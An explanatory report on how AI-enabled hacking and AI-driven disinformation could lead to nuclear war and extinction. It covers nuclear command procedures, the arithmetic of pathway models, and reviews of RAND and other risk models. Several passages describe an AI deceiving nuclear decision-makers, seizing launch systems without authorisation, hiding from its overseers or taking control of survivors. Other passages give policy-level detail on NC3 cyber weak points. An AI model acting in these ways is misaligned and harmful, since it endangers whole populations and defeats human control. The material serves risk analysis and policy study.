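# AI-enabled hacking, social crisis and nuclear war in models of human extinction

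## How nuclear weapons are commanded and how risk pathways are modelled

In some accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, it helps cause a nuclear war. In one version, attackers use AI to break into the networks that warn of incoming missiles or carry launch orders. In another, AI-made falsehoods and public disorder worsen an international crisis. In both, the leaders of a nuclear-armed state decide to fire, the other side fires back, and the war and resulting famine kill everyone. Whether that could happen depends on practical details, such as how long a president has to decide and who checks a warning first. Estimates of how likely it is also depend on how one combines several uncertain steps into a single probability.

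### From missile warning to launch

Governments control nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which consist of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support a decision and carry launch orders. The American system is the best documented. It has around 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without one overall design.

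The command system has to meet two demands, known together as "always/never". A launch order from the president must always get through, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and no weapon must ever go off by accident or without that order. The demands conflict because each safeguard against accidental or unauthorized use could also block a real order.

A large Russian missile attack would be the hardest test. The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles would take around thirty minutes to arrive from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero, gave a minute-by-minute timeline of the half-hour case in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust.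 The data go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Omaha; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. Ground radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen.

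The radar data matter because US warning centres base their assessment on two independent sources that work by different physics, usually infrared sensors and radar. This practice is called dual phenomenology. A fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. But the practice does not bind the president, who could order a launch before the radar data arrive, as Knight-Boyle points out in *All the King's Weapons* (2025).

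If confidence is medium or high, the president joins an emergency conference somewhere between minutes four and nine. Normally duty officers join first and cabinet members later, but in a massive surprise attack, Knight-Boyle expects the officer in charge to bring in the president at once. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers take part if they get on the line in time, which Blair notes they sometimes fail to do in exercises and real events. STRATCOM's commander then has about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses. The responses come from the "black book", a short menu of prepared strikes kept in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. Planners can build a new option during a crisis, but only a small one in the time available.

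In Blair's timeline, the president has from minute ten to minute seventeen to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, counts only the time for weighing options, which it puts at two or three minutes at best.

It takes about three more minutes to turn the decision into an order. The president reads out a code from a card, called the "biscuit", which confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. Officers at the Pentagon then write an Emergency Action Message of roughly 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews check the message against sealed cards from their safes, enter the plan and turn their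 keys. Land-based missiles can leave their silos from minute 22, about five minutes before the first Russian warheads arrive. Submarines need around fifteen minutes after the order to launch their missiles. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

### Who can stop a launch

The warning teams can stop the process early by reporting that they do not believe the alert, and the president can stop it by not ordering a launch. The checks are weaker once the president decides to launch. The president needs nobody's agreement to give the order, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it if it is lawful. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

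Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask the operations centre what was going on if a president phoned unprompted and asked for a nuclear strike. He would then tell the president that the command needed more information. Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind and told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. Officers further down the chain would have had no duty to follow Schlesinger's instruction.

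Launch crews are a weak check on a bad order. Land-based crews work underground, don't know why an order was given, and are trained to presume that an authenticated order is lawful. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to fire them all, so six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing the launch. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

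All of these checks work better when there is time. If the president orders a strike unprompted, the people on the line have reason to ask why. If their screens already show missiles in the air, they can see a reason, and each further question uses up minutes. Anyone who could corrupt the warning data could therefore create the conditions in which the human checks are weakest.

### Launch on warning and second-strike capability

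Launch on warning means firing in response to warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed. US policy keeps this as an option, usually under the name "launch under attack". The main military reason is that silos are in fixed, known locations, so missiles left in them may not survive an attack.

The alternative to launching on warning is to absorb the attack and then retaliate. A country that can do so has a second-strike capability. American submarines at sea would probably survive a strike on US territory, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher stresses that a president does not have to launch on warning and that US forces could still retaliate after an attack. Under one proposal, "decide under attack", the president would choose a response while the missiles are in flight but delay its execution until a set time. Dumbacher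 doubts that the military would adopt it.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues recommended keeping the faster option. They argued that an enemy who expects a prompt reply is less likely to attack, and that in some situations waiting would leave the United States worse off. They accepted that haste raises the risk of miscalculation.

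Critics and defenders disagree mostly about how a president would behave. Blair argued that the procedure itself could lead a president to "retaliate" against a false alarm. Defenders reply that the president can always wait and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. The defenders are probably right in peacetime, but their argument is much weaker during a war or a severe crisis, when the president already half expects an attack.

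A second strike also requires surviving weapons and a president who can still communicate with the forces that control them. Chambers and colleagues identify loss of that contact as a source of time pressure in a large attack. A leader who fears losing contact has a reason to fire early even if every submarine is safe.

### How other nuclear states differ

Russia's nuclear posture is the closest to that of the United States. Both countries keep warheads on operational missiles, and both have warning systems meant to let them launch before those missiles are destroyed. The Russian president holds launch authority, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff carry similar briefcases, and outsiders do not know for certain whether they must take part in a launch order. Russia also has a back-up system, Perimeter, that can send launch codes by rocket if the normal links fail.

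China has traditionally accepted a slower response. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. The Central Military Commission, the top military body of party and state, holds launch authority. Analysts describe six alert stages, from everyday readiness to the Commission's formal launch order, so a Chinese launch would normally follow visible preparation.

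The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues think the same evidence could fit a plan to disperse and protect the force, and commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading. If China does adopt launch on warning, it may do so without the American practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found Chinese military researchers more interested in using AI to merge data from many sensors into a single, fast assessment than in that practice. Merging the data can improve accuracy, but it makes it harder to see when a single faulty sensor has caused an alarm. Richter and Tom acknowledge that the secrecy of the Chinese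 system rules out high confidence in their findings.

In both India and Pakistan, a national command authority under the prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons, though Pakistan's army has great influence over that decision. India, unlike Pakistan, has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, with some exceptions. Analysts believe that both countries have kept most warheads separate from their launchers in peacetime, although India may be doing so less as it adopts missile submarines and sealed missile canisters. Separate storage slows a launch, but missiles can fly between the two countries in minutes, which leaves little time to respond to a warning.

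### Four ways a nuclear war can begin

The first pathway is a deliberate first strike, in which a leader launches a nuclear attack outside any existing war and without believing that one is coming from the other side. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. China has ruled out first use, but its officials have privately said that a conventional attack on its nuclear forces could be an exception.

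Escalation from a conventional war also involves a deliberate order, but one given after fighting has begun, by a side that is losing or fears for its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule. According to Dumbacher, most analysts now see miscalculation or escalation in a crisis or conventional war as a greater risk than a massive surprise attack.

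In a response to false warning, a leader orders a nuclear strike in the mistaken belief that the country is under attack. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and none led to a launch. This kind of war depends heavily on launch on warning, because a government that waits for warheads to land before retaliating will learn that the warning was false.

An unauthorised launch is one that the person with lawful authority did not order. Locks, codes and two-person rules are meant to prevent it, and Knight-Boyle rates the chance of such a launch as extremely low. Mistakes in the chain of command are still possible. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

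Real cases may fit more than one of these routes. A false warning during a war over Taiwan would belong under both escalation and false warning, and officers might believe an alarm then that they would dismiss at a calmer time. Anyone estimating the probability of each route has to assign such a case to one of them or count it twice.

### The arithmetic of a pathway model

A pathway model describes how a first event leads step by step to a harm, with or without a probability on each step. Take a chain of three. In step A, a cyberattack disrupts a nuclear state's missile warning in a given year. In step B, that state's leaders launch. In step C, the war ends in human extinction. The probability of the whole chain is:

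P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, that B follows A 1 time in 20, and that C follows both 1 time in 50. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that all three happen.

Most mistakes with this formula come from neglecting the word "given". For example, the chance of a launch in an average year might be 1 in 1,000. Using that figure instead of the 1 in 20 lowers the answer fiftyfold, to 1 in 5 million. The lower answer is wrong because a launch is more likely in a year when someone has disrupted the warning system than in an average year.

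Long chains are prone to a related error. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a total of about 11 per cent, which is correct if each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Often some steps are more likely than that, and an author who cautiously assigns 80 per cent to a step that the earlier ones have made almost certain will get too low a total.

The product also doesn't show whether the cyberattack caused the launch, because some launches in years with a cyberattack would have happened anyway. To estimate how much the attack adds to the risk, a modeller has to subtract the chance of a launch in an otherwise similar year without an attack.

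Several chains can lead to the same end, and then their probabilities add. The exact rule subtracts the overlap:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

If chain X has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and chain Y has a chance of 3 in 100,000, and the two are unrelated, the chance of both is about 3 in 10 billion. That is small enough to ignore, so the total risk is about 4 in 100,000. Chain X's weight, or share of the total risk, is then one quarter. Adding probabilities this way fails when they are large, since 60 per cent and 50 per cent would add up to 110 per cent. It also fails when rare chains partly describe the same events, like the false warning during a Taiwan war.

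Risk estimates also depend on the period they cover. A constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 1 in 2,000 over fifty years, so comparing an annual figure with a figure for the century requires converting one of them.

### Nuclear use, catastrophe and extinction

A chain also needs a clearly defined end. Nuclear use means detonating at least one nuclear weapon in an attack. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10 per cent or more, which today would be over 800 million people. Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

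These categories overlap, but they are not successive levels of severity. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, but a lasting worldwide tyranny could also count as one without killing a tenth of humanity. Humanity could recover over generations from a nuclear war that killed a billion people.

Nuclear use, global catastrophe and extinction can have very different probabilities. Suppose that nuclear use has a probability of 1 in 100, that it leads to a global catastrophe 1 time in 10, and that such a catastrophe ends in extinction 1 time in 100. The risk of extinction by this route is then 1 in 100,000, and using the probability of nuclear use in its place would overstate it a thousandfold.

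## How extinction models draw the path from AI to nuclear war

A model of how AI leads to nuclear war needs a causal story before anyone can add numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe risk modelling as building scenarios that run from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Four published models that bear on nuclear war set out scenarios without estimating their likelihood or severity. They differ on where the path begins and what counts as its end.

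There is no standard model of the path from AI to nuclear war to compare the others with. The field also lacks a consolidated overview of existing models, so the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are collecting them for a review, *Solving the Right Problem*.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, as Michael Vermeer explained in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, since no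 list of scenarios is complete.

The team took three threats that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. For each, they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone. Neither the collapse of society nor a catastrophe with survivors counted as extinction. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and did not estimate a probability. Vermeer doubts that forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which often put the risk between 0 and 10 per cent, are much use to policymakers.

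The report describes three ways in which AI could bring about nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article that quotes it at length:

- A government deliberately puts AI models into the chain of people and systems that decide on nuclear use.
- AI deceives the people who have authority over nuclear weapons. "Soft" disinformation consists of messages about an adversary or a political system that persuade leaders a strike is necessary. "Hard" disinformation consists of manipulated technical data or signals.
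- AI gains control of nuclear systems without authorisation, at some future time when safeguards are weak. It would most likely do this through computer networks and not by physical means.

Hard disinformation could cause a corrupted sensor network to show a president a false warning. Soft disinformation is closer to the path through social crisis, meaning widespread disorder or loss of trust within a country. Unauthorised control could lead to an unauthorised launch, however well the leaders judged the evidence.

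These three ways are alternatives, but The Sociable's summary presents them as all being required: people would have to give an AI decision-making powers, the AI would have to deceive them, and it would need access to the launch systems. That reading makes nuclear war look much less likely than RAND's structure implies, because requiring all three means multiplying their probabilities instead of adding them.

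According to RAND, an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems such as launch equipment or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and hiding it, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers died. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of them would fail, but thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

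Starting a nuclear war would take less than causing human extinction. A person could use AI to corrupt warning data without wanting to kill everyone, and the AI would not have to survive the war. The four abilities are therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to cause a launch.

RAND researchers who studied the nuclear scenario "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (global cooling from the soot of burning cities) would most likely leave survivors. The fires would put up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. These limits on the effects of a nuclear war do not make it any less likely that AI would lead to a launch.

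The team reached different conclusions about the other two scenarios. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They judged that mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, which might refute their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would contribute. They considered extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately tried to cause it.

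That last finding matters here because nobody intends extinction in most versions of the hacking and social-crisis paths. On RAND's account, such a war would be a catastrophe, but some people would survive. RAND also considered combinations of threats. By Vermeer's figures, a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to the report, a less deadly pathogen could still end humanity if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Nuclear war could therefore contribute to extinction even if it could not cause it alone, and assessing each threat separately will miss that contribution.

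### Whether an AI would need to kill everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the groups behind the literature review, thinks RAND tested the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), notes that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

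The Observatory also sees no reason why a far more capable AI would limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. It points out that RAND treated two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. In the Observatory's reading, RAND denied that these risks were existential only because it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction.

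One commenter on the post answered that RAND had deliberately asked only about techniques that could kill everyone, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. The commenter argued that taking control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and that critics ought to offer a concrete strategy that would. The response was that control does make killing easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under false pretenses, and has no deadline.

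The commenter is right about what RAND set out to test, and the Observatory is right that a negative answer to RAND's question gives little reassurance about AI in general. But the Observatory's objection is weaker for the nuclear path than for other paths, because it depends on an AI that seeks power and can hold it. If human attackers used AI to corrupt a warning system and a war followed, nobody would be in control afterwards.

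A takeover through nuclear war would be a separate path with more steps. The AI would have to start a war or credibly threaten one, keep its power supply and data centres running, and then govern the survivors. The bombing of Rotterdam is a weak precedent for governing the survivors, because a German army was already in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender.

### Where the maps leave out nuclear war

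RAND started with nuclear war and asked whether it could end in extinction, while Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, started with AI and asked what harm might follow. Chin divided each of six commonly discussed risks into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. Two of the six relate directly to the path to nuclear war.

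In the cyber pathway, the hazard is a model with offensive hacking capabilities and the event is a cyberattack. The consequences include damaged critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and "increased international conflicts". In the geopolitical pathway, countries race to develop AI and tensions rise. The hazard is the destabilised international environment, almost any event could be the trigger, and the consequence is conflict and war.

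Neither description mentions nuclear war. Chin does include nuclear weapons in a pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the hazard there is a model that could help a malicious user develop such weapons, and the worked example is biological. Chin gives human extinction as the consequence in only one of the six pathways, sudden loss of control, where a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones.

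Joining the cyber pathway to the geopolitical one could produce most of the hacking path, since the first ends in international conflict and the second starts from tension. Chin allows for such combinations and gives the example of an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to attack an autonomous weapons system with AI-enabled hacking. Chin classifies the cyber risk as intentional and linear, but the geopolitical risk as unintentional and non-linear, meaning that small triggers can grow unpredictably into large events. An attacker could intend the break-in but not the war, which would be inadvertent escalation, where one side does not expect the other to see its act as escalatory.

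Chin's historical precedents also stop short of nuclear use, so the step from higher tension to a nuclear launch has to rest on other evidence. The precedent for the cyber pathway is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet is good evidence that hacking can physically damage a nuclear site, but Iran did not go to war over it. The precedent for the geopolitical pathway is the Cold War, which fuelled wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan without direct fighting between the superpowers.

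Chin acknowledges that each pathway is a single example scenario and that the work does not assign probabilities or severities. The maps show where someone could intervene, for example by limiting what a model can do or by strengthening cyber defences. Stopping at "international conflict" may be enough for that purpose, but an estimate of extinction risk would have to go several steps further.

### A separate argument for every arrow

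Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki address those missing steps. In a schematic chain, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out seven stages:

AI-related hazard → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failure to intervene → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failure to preserve or recover → existential outcome

They require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each arrow. Proof that AI can break into a military network would support the first arrow and tell us nothing about the last. The order is only illustrative, since stages can coincide or drop out. The Sienickis decline to estimate a probability of extinction, but they do show how the parts of such an estimate would fit together:

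P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Here C is a specified AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. E is human extinction, irreversible collapse, or the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Q is the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. The second term covers cases where E happens without C, such as through a gradual transfer of power to machines.

RAND's report examined one of the three outcomes, extinction, after catastrophes of specified kinds. The Existential Risk Observatory worries about a takeover with few deaths, which would mostly fall under the formula's second term. The two sides of the dispute over the report could therefore agree about how many people would survive a nuclear war and still disagree widely about the total risk from AI. A nuclear war belongs in the first term. Even if everyone accepted RAND's view that it would leave survivors,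 they would still have to ask whether the survivors could rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against counting safeguards without checking what they depend on. Two systems can fail together because one brings down the other, or because both rely on the same component. The American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar would be a weaker safeguard if both sets of data passed through one network, because an intruder there might be able to falsify both. Effects can also run in a circle, which a straight chain of arrows cannot show. For example, a communications failure can slow repairs, and the delay then prolongs the failure.

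They worry that a military conflict could escalate because one side may mistake an error for a deliberate act, while automation leaves less time to check. This could happen without any AI deciding to start a war. They also argue that researchers should study how false information affects coordination and crisis response, because the quantity of synthetic content is not a sufficient measure of harm. This is a demanding standard for the social-crisis branch, since even a million fake videos would matter little if they didn't change what officials or the public did. A single forged intelligence report might matter much more.

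The Sienickis note that hacking, misinformation and military errors happen without advanced AI. A modeller has to show how AI changes the likelihood, scale or speed of these events. The framework's weakness is its generality. It would apply to a financial crash about as well as to a missile alert, and it includes no details as specific as a president having seven minutes to decide.

### Six ways AI could make a nuclear launch more likely

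Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, address the command system much more directly. They list six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, two of which correspond to the hacking and social-crisis branches.

The first of the two is the use of AI to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Victims often cannot tell quickly who attacked them or why, so they may blame the wrong country or misread the attack's purpose. An attack on conventional forces can also look like an attack on nuclear forces, because the two sometimes share satellites, networks or bases, which analysts call entanglement.

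The second is damage to the information that leaders and societies rely on. When people cannot agree on what is true, they find it harder to coordinate, including on calming a nuclear crisis. A third party could exploit the confusion to set two nuclear states against each other. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation. It can also begin with a cyberattack on either state's command system.

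The remaining four do not need a hacker or a propagandist:

- AI in neighbouring systems could fail and affect NC3 indirectly. Examples are electricity grids, computers that supply intelligence, and the vehicles that carry or guard warheads.
- AI could speed up a conflict and leave less time for decisions. The belief that a rival has such systems may be enough to make a government rush, even if the rival has not deployed them.
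- AI could weaken confidence in second-strike capability. If autonomous drones could track missile submarines, one side might be tempted to strike first and the other might fear that it would.
- A government could let AI authorise launches or choose targets without human supervision. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions.

Two of these, time pressure and doubts about retaliation, would make both branches more dangerous. A leader who fears losing the submarines will react differently to a strange radar reading than one who is sure they are safe. The chance of launch after a cyberattack therefore depends on how else AI has changed the military balance by then.

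The risk also depends on the country. Maas and colleagues list factors including how quickly a state's forces can fire, how old and vulnerable its computer systems are, and whether it talks to its rivals. A risk estimate for the United States, which keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, would not apply to a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles.

Two of Maas and colleagues' definitions could mislead readers who compare their model with the others. They use "inadvertent escalation" for nuclear use based on incorrect information, which is narrower than the usual meaning. They also set a low threshold for a global catastrophe: at least one million deaths within several years, across several regions. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. Both death tolls are far below the common threshold of 10 per cent of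 humanity. A regional nuclear war could therefore be a global catastrophe for Maas and colleagues but fall far short of the 10 per cent threshold and not meet RAND's test.

### Both branches in one diagram

None of these models contains the whole path, but together they supply most of its parts. The table below shows two branches, each running down through its own links and then through the shared links at the bottom. Each row needs its own evidence, assuming the earlier links in that branch have already happened.

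| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking 1 | AI gives attackers uplift: more attacks, or a better chance of success, even though defenders use AI too | Comparisons of attackers with and without AI, against realistic defences |
| Hacking 2 | Attackers get into NC3, or into a network or power supply that it needs | Security audits, authorised test attacks and past break-ins |
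| Hacking 3 | They falsify warning data or cut communications, or the victim finds them and suspects an attack is coming | Tests of what intruders could change and how soon operators would notice |
| Hacking 4 | Leaders conclude that an attack has begun or that they will soon be unable to retaliate | Past false alarms and crisis exercises with officials |
| Crisis 1 | AI adds false information or disorder beyond what would have occurred anyway | Comparisons of similar events with and without AI-made content |
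| Crisis 2 | The disorder starts or worsens a confrontation between nuclear states, or the false information reaches leaders | Histories of international crises and cases of deceived officials |
| Crisis 3 | Leaders conclude that the other side is about to attack or that they must use nuclear weapons | Records of past nuclear crises and crisis exercises |
| Shared 1 | A leader orders a launch and nobody stops it | Launch procedures and past cases in which people did stop or delay action |
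| Shared 2 | The other side retaliates and the war grows to many weapons | Military doctrine, war plans and war games |
| Shared 3 | The war kills a large share of humanity | Estimates of blast and fallout deaths, and models of climate and harvests |
| Shared 4 | The survivors die out | Studies of food supply, isolated populations and recovery |

Events in one branch can also make events in another more likely. An attack on a power grid could start a social crisis, which links Hacking 2 to Crisis 2. A country in a tense confrontation is more likely to believe a false warning, so Crisis 2 raises the probability of Hacking 4.

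If intruders could send a valid launch order themselves, the path would skip from Hacking 2 to Shared 2, and the leaders' beliefs and restraint would make no difference. Other routes branch off before the table's last row. After Shared 2 or Shared 3, civilisation might collapse for good while people survived, or an AI might take control of what was left. Both would be existential catastrophes without immediate extinction, and the case for each would need evidence for links that the table does not contain.

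## What a cyberattack could do to nuclear command systems

The danger of a break-in to an NC3 network depends on what the intruders can do once inside. Published assessments mostly discuss four possibilities: an unauthorised launch, a false warning of attack, cut or slowed communications, and the theft of information about a country's forces. Only an unauthorised launch would bypass the country's leaders; the effects of the other three would depend on how leaders reacted.

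There is little direct evidence of what a cyberattack could do to nuclear command systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system when they wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The nearest case comes from a press report that US hackers got into parts of North Korea's missile programme and made tests fail. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) cite this case as an example of what is possible.

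The assessments therefore rely on expert judgement, past accidents and tests of other military computers. NTI convened a group of former officials, retired officers and specialists, including a former head of STRATCOM, and the group worked through four attack scenarios in 2017. One member, Andrew Futter, examines how hacking and information warfare make nuclear forces harder to manage in *Hacking the bomb* (2018).

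None of these authors gives a probability for any of the four effects. Unal and Lewis thought the likelihood of attempted attacks was "relatively high and increasing", but found the odds hard to quantify and recommended describing threat levels in words. Together, the assessments suggest that theft of information is the most likely of the four effects and an unauthorised launch the least likely.

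### An unauthorised launch

To cause a launch directly, outsiders would have to get into closed networks, produce an order that passed authentication, and have crews carry it out. To prevent this, operators keep the most sensitive computers off the internet, a practice called air-gapping. Crews check each order against sealed codes, and many weapons have a coded lock called a Permissive Action Link, so network access would not be enough without the codes. According to Unal and Lewis, the US Navy also requires submarines to surface and confirm a launch order that arrives at an unexpected time.

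Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered a forged launch order "less credible than other scenarios", though they thought the risk might grow. Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* that any cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities". A government with those capabilities would rarely want to make a rival launch nuclear weapons, especially when its own country might be the target.

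The safeguards are weaker than they appear. Stuxnet, the software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, reached computers that were air-gapped, meaning they had no internet connection. Unal and Lewis concluded from this and later laboratory work that governments should stop relying on air gaps and add other layers of security. They also cite an Obama administration report that found that links to the internet created potential weaknesses in the silos of the Minuteman, the US land-based nuclear missile.

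Codes protect a weapon only if people use them properly. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk on a book of the same name, Stanford cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin (2021) noted that the lock codes on Minuteman III missiles were all zeros in the mid-1970s. He attributes such choices to the "always/never" conflict, in which weapons must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Military officers care most that a valid order gets through, so they have an incentive to weaken a safeguard that might block one.

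Authentication codes provide most of the protection against a forged launch order. Launch crews are trained to trust an authenticated order, so they would add little protection if the codes failed. Lin expects attackers who want an improper launch to focus on deceiving or compromising people in the chain of command.

Attackers could also try to gain physical control of a weapon. In one of NTI's scenarios, the security systems fail at a European base that stores US bombs, and a weapon later turns out to be missing. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point to the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, when Incirlik Air Base, which stored US nuclear weapons, lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander, though nobody took a weapon. A theft could lead to war between nuclear states only if the thieves set off the bomb and a government blamed another nuclear power for it.

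### A false warning

To deceive leaders with a false warning, an attacker would have to insert false data somewhere between the sensors and the screens that officers watch. The second type of sensor would then have to appear to confirm the warning, or leaders would have to act before its data arrived. The officers who assess the data would also have to believe it.

Asked whether this could happen, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer answered "Absolutely", though they accepted that the warning systems are well protected. Their main evidence was two accidents, in 1980 and 1983. A third, in 1979, fits the same pattern.

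On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training tape and had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD later set up a separate site for testing.

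In June 1980, displays at US command centres again showed incoming missiles. This time the numbers kept changing, and the screens in different centres did not match. Bomber crews started their engines before NORAD established that its sensors had detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a failed chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's data to the other centres.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated five incoming US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. Soviet ground radar never detected any missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

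In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered the system after the sensors. Having two types of sensor gave officers an independent way to check their screens, but did not keep the false data off them. The 1983 error was in the satellite readings, a kind of fault that a second type of sensor should catch. In all three cases, someone also had to doubt the screen and have enough time to act on that doubt.

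These accidents are an uncertain guide to a deliberate attack. The false warnings looked odd, with flickering totals in one case and an improbably small attack in another. An attacker would try to make the warning plausible and could wait for a crisis. One who understood the system might also try to interfere with the checks that ended the earlier alarms. But each accident began inside the system, and an attacker would first have to get in and remain unnoticed. The accidents prove that false data can reach the screens, but they are much weaker evidence that an outsider could put it there, so Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's "Absolutely" is too confident.

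Sensor data from both sources also pass through shared centres. Unal and Lewis warn that if intruders compromised some of these centres, officers would at least lose confidence in the two-sensor check. Officers could then find it harder to dismiss a false alarm, or could distrust a real warning.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought a non-state group or a third party was the most plausible source of a false warning. They thought a hostile state was more likely to disrupt the warning system to hide a real attack. Terrorists might want two nuclear powers to fight but lack the skills of a state, while the most capable states would usually be among the victims of such a war. A third government that hoped to gain from the war could have both the motive and the skills. AI could also give weaker groups abilities that only states have had.

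### Cut or slowed communications

Cutting communications requires less of an attacker than forging an order or a convincing warning, because the attacker does not need the codes or need anyone to believe a false message. But the disruption would have to last and affect the back-up links as well as the main ones.

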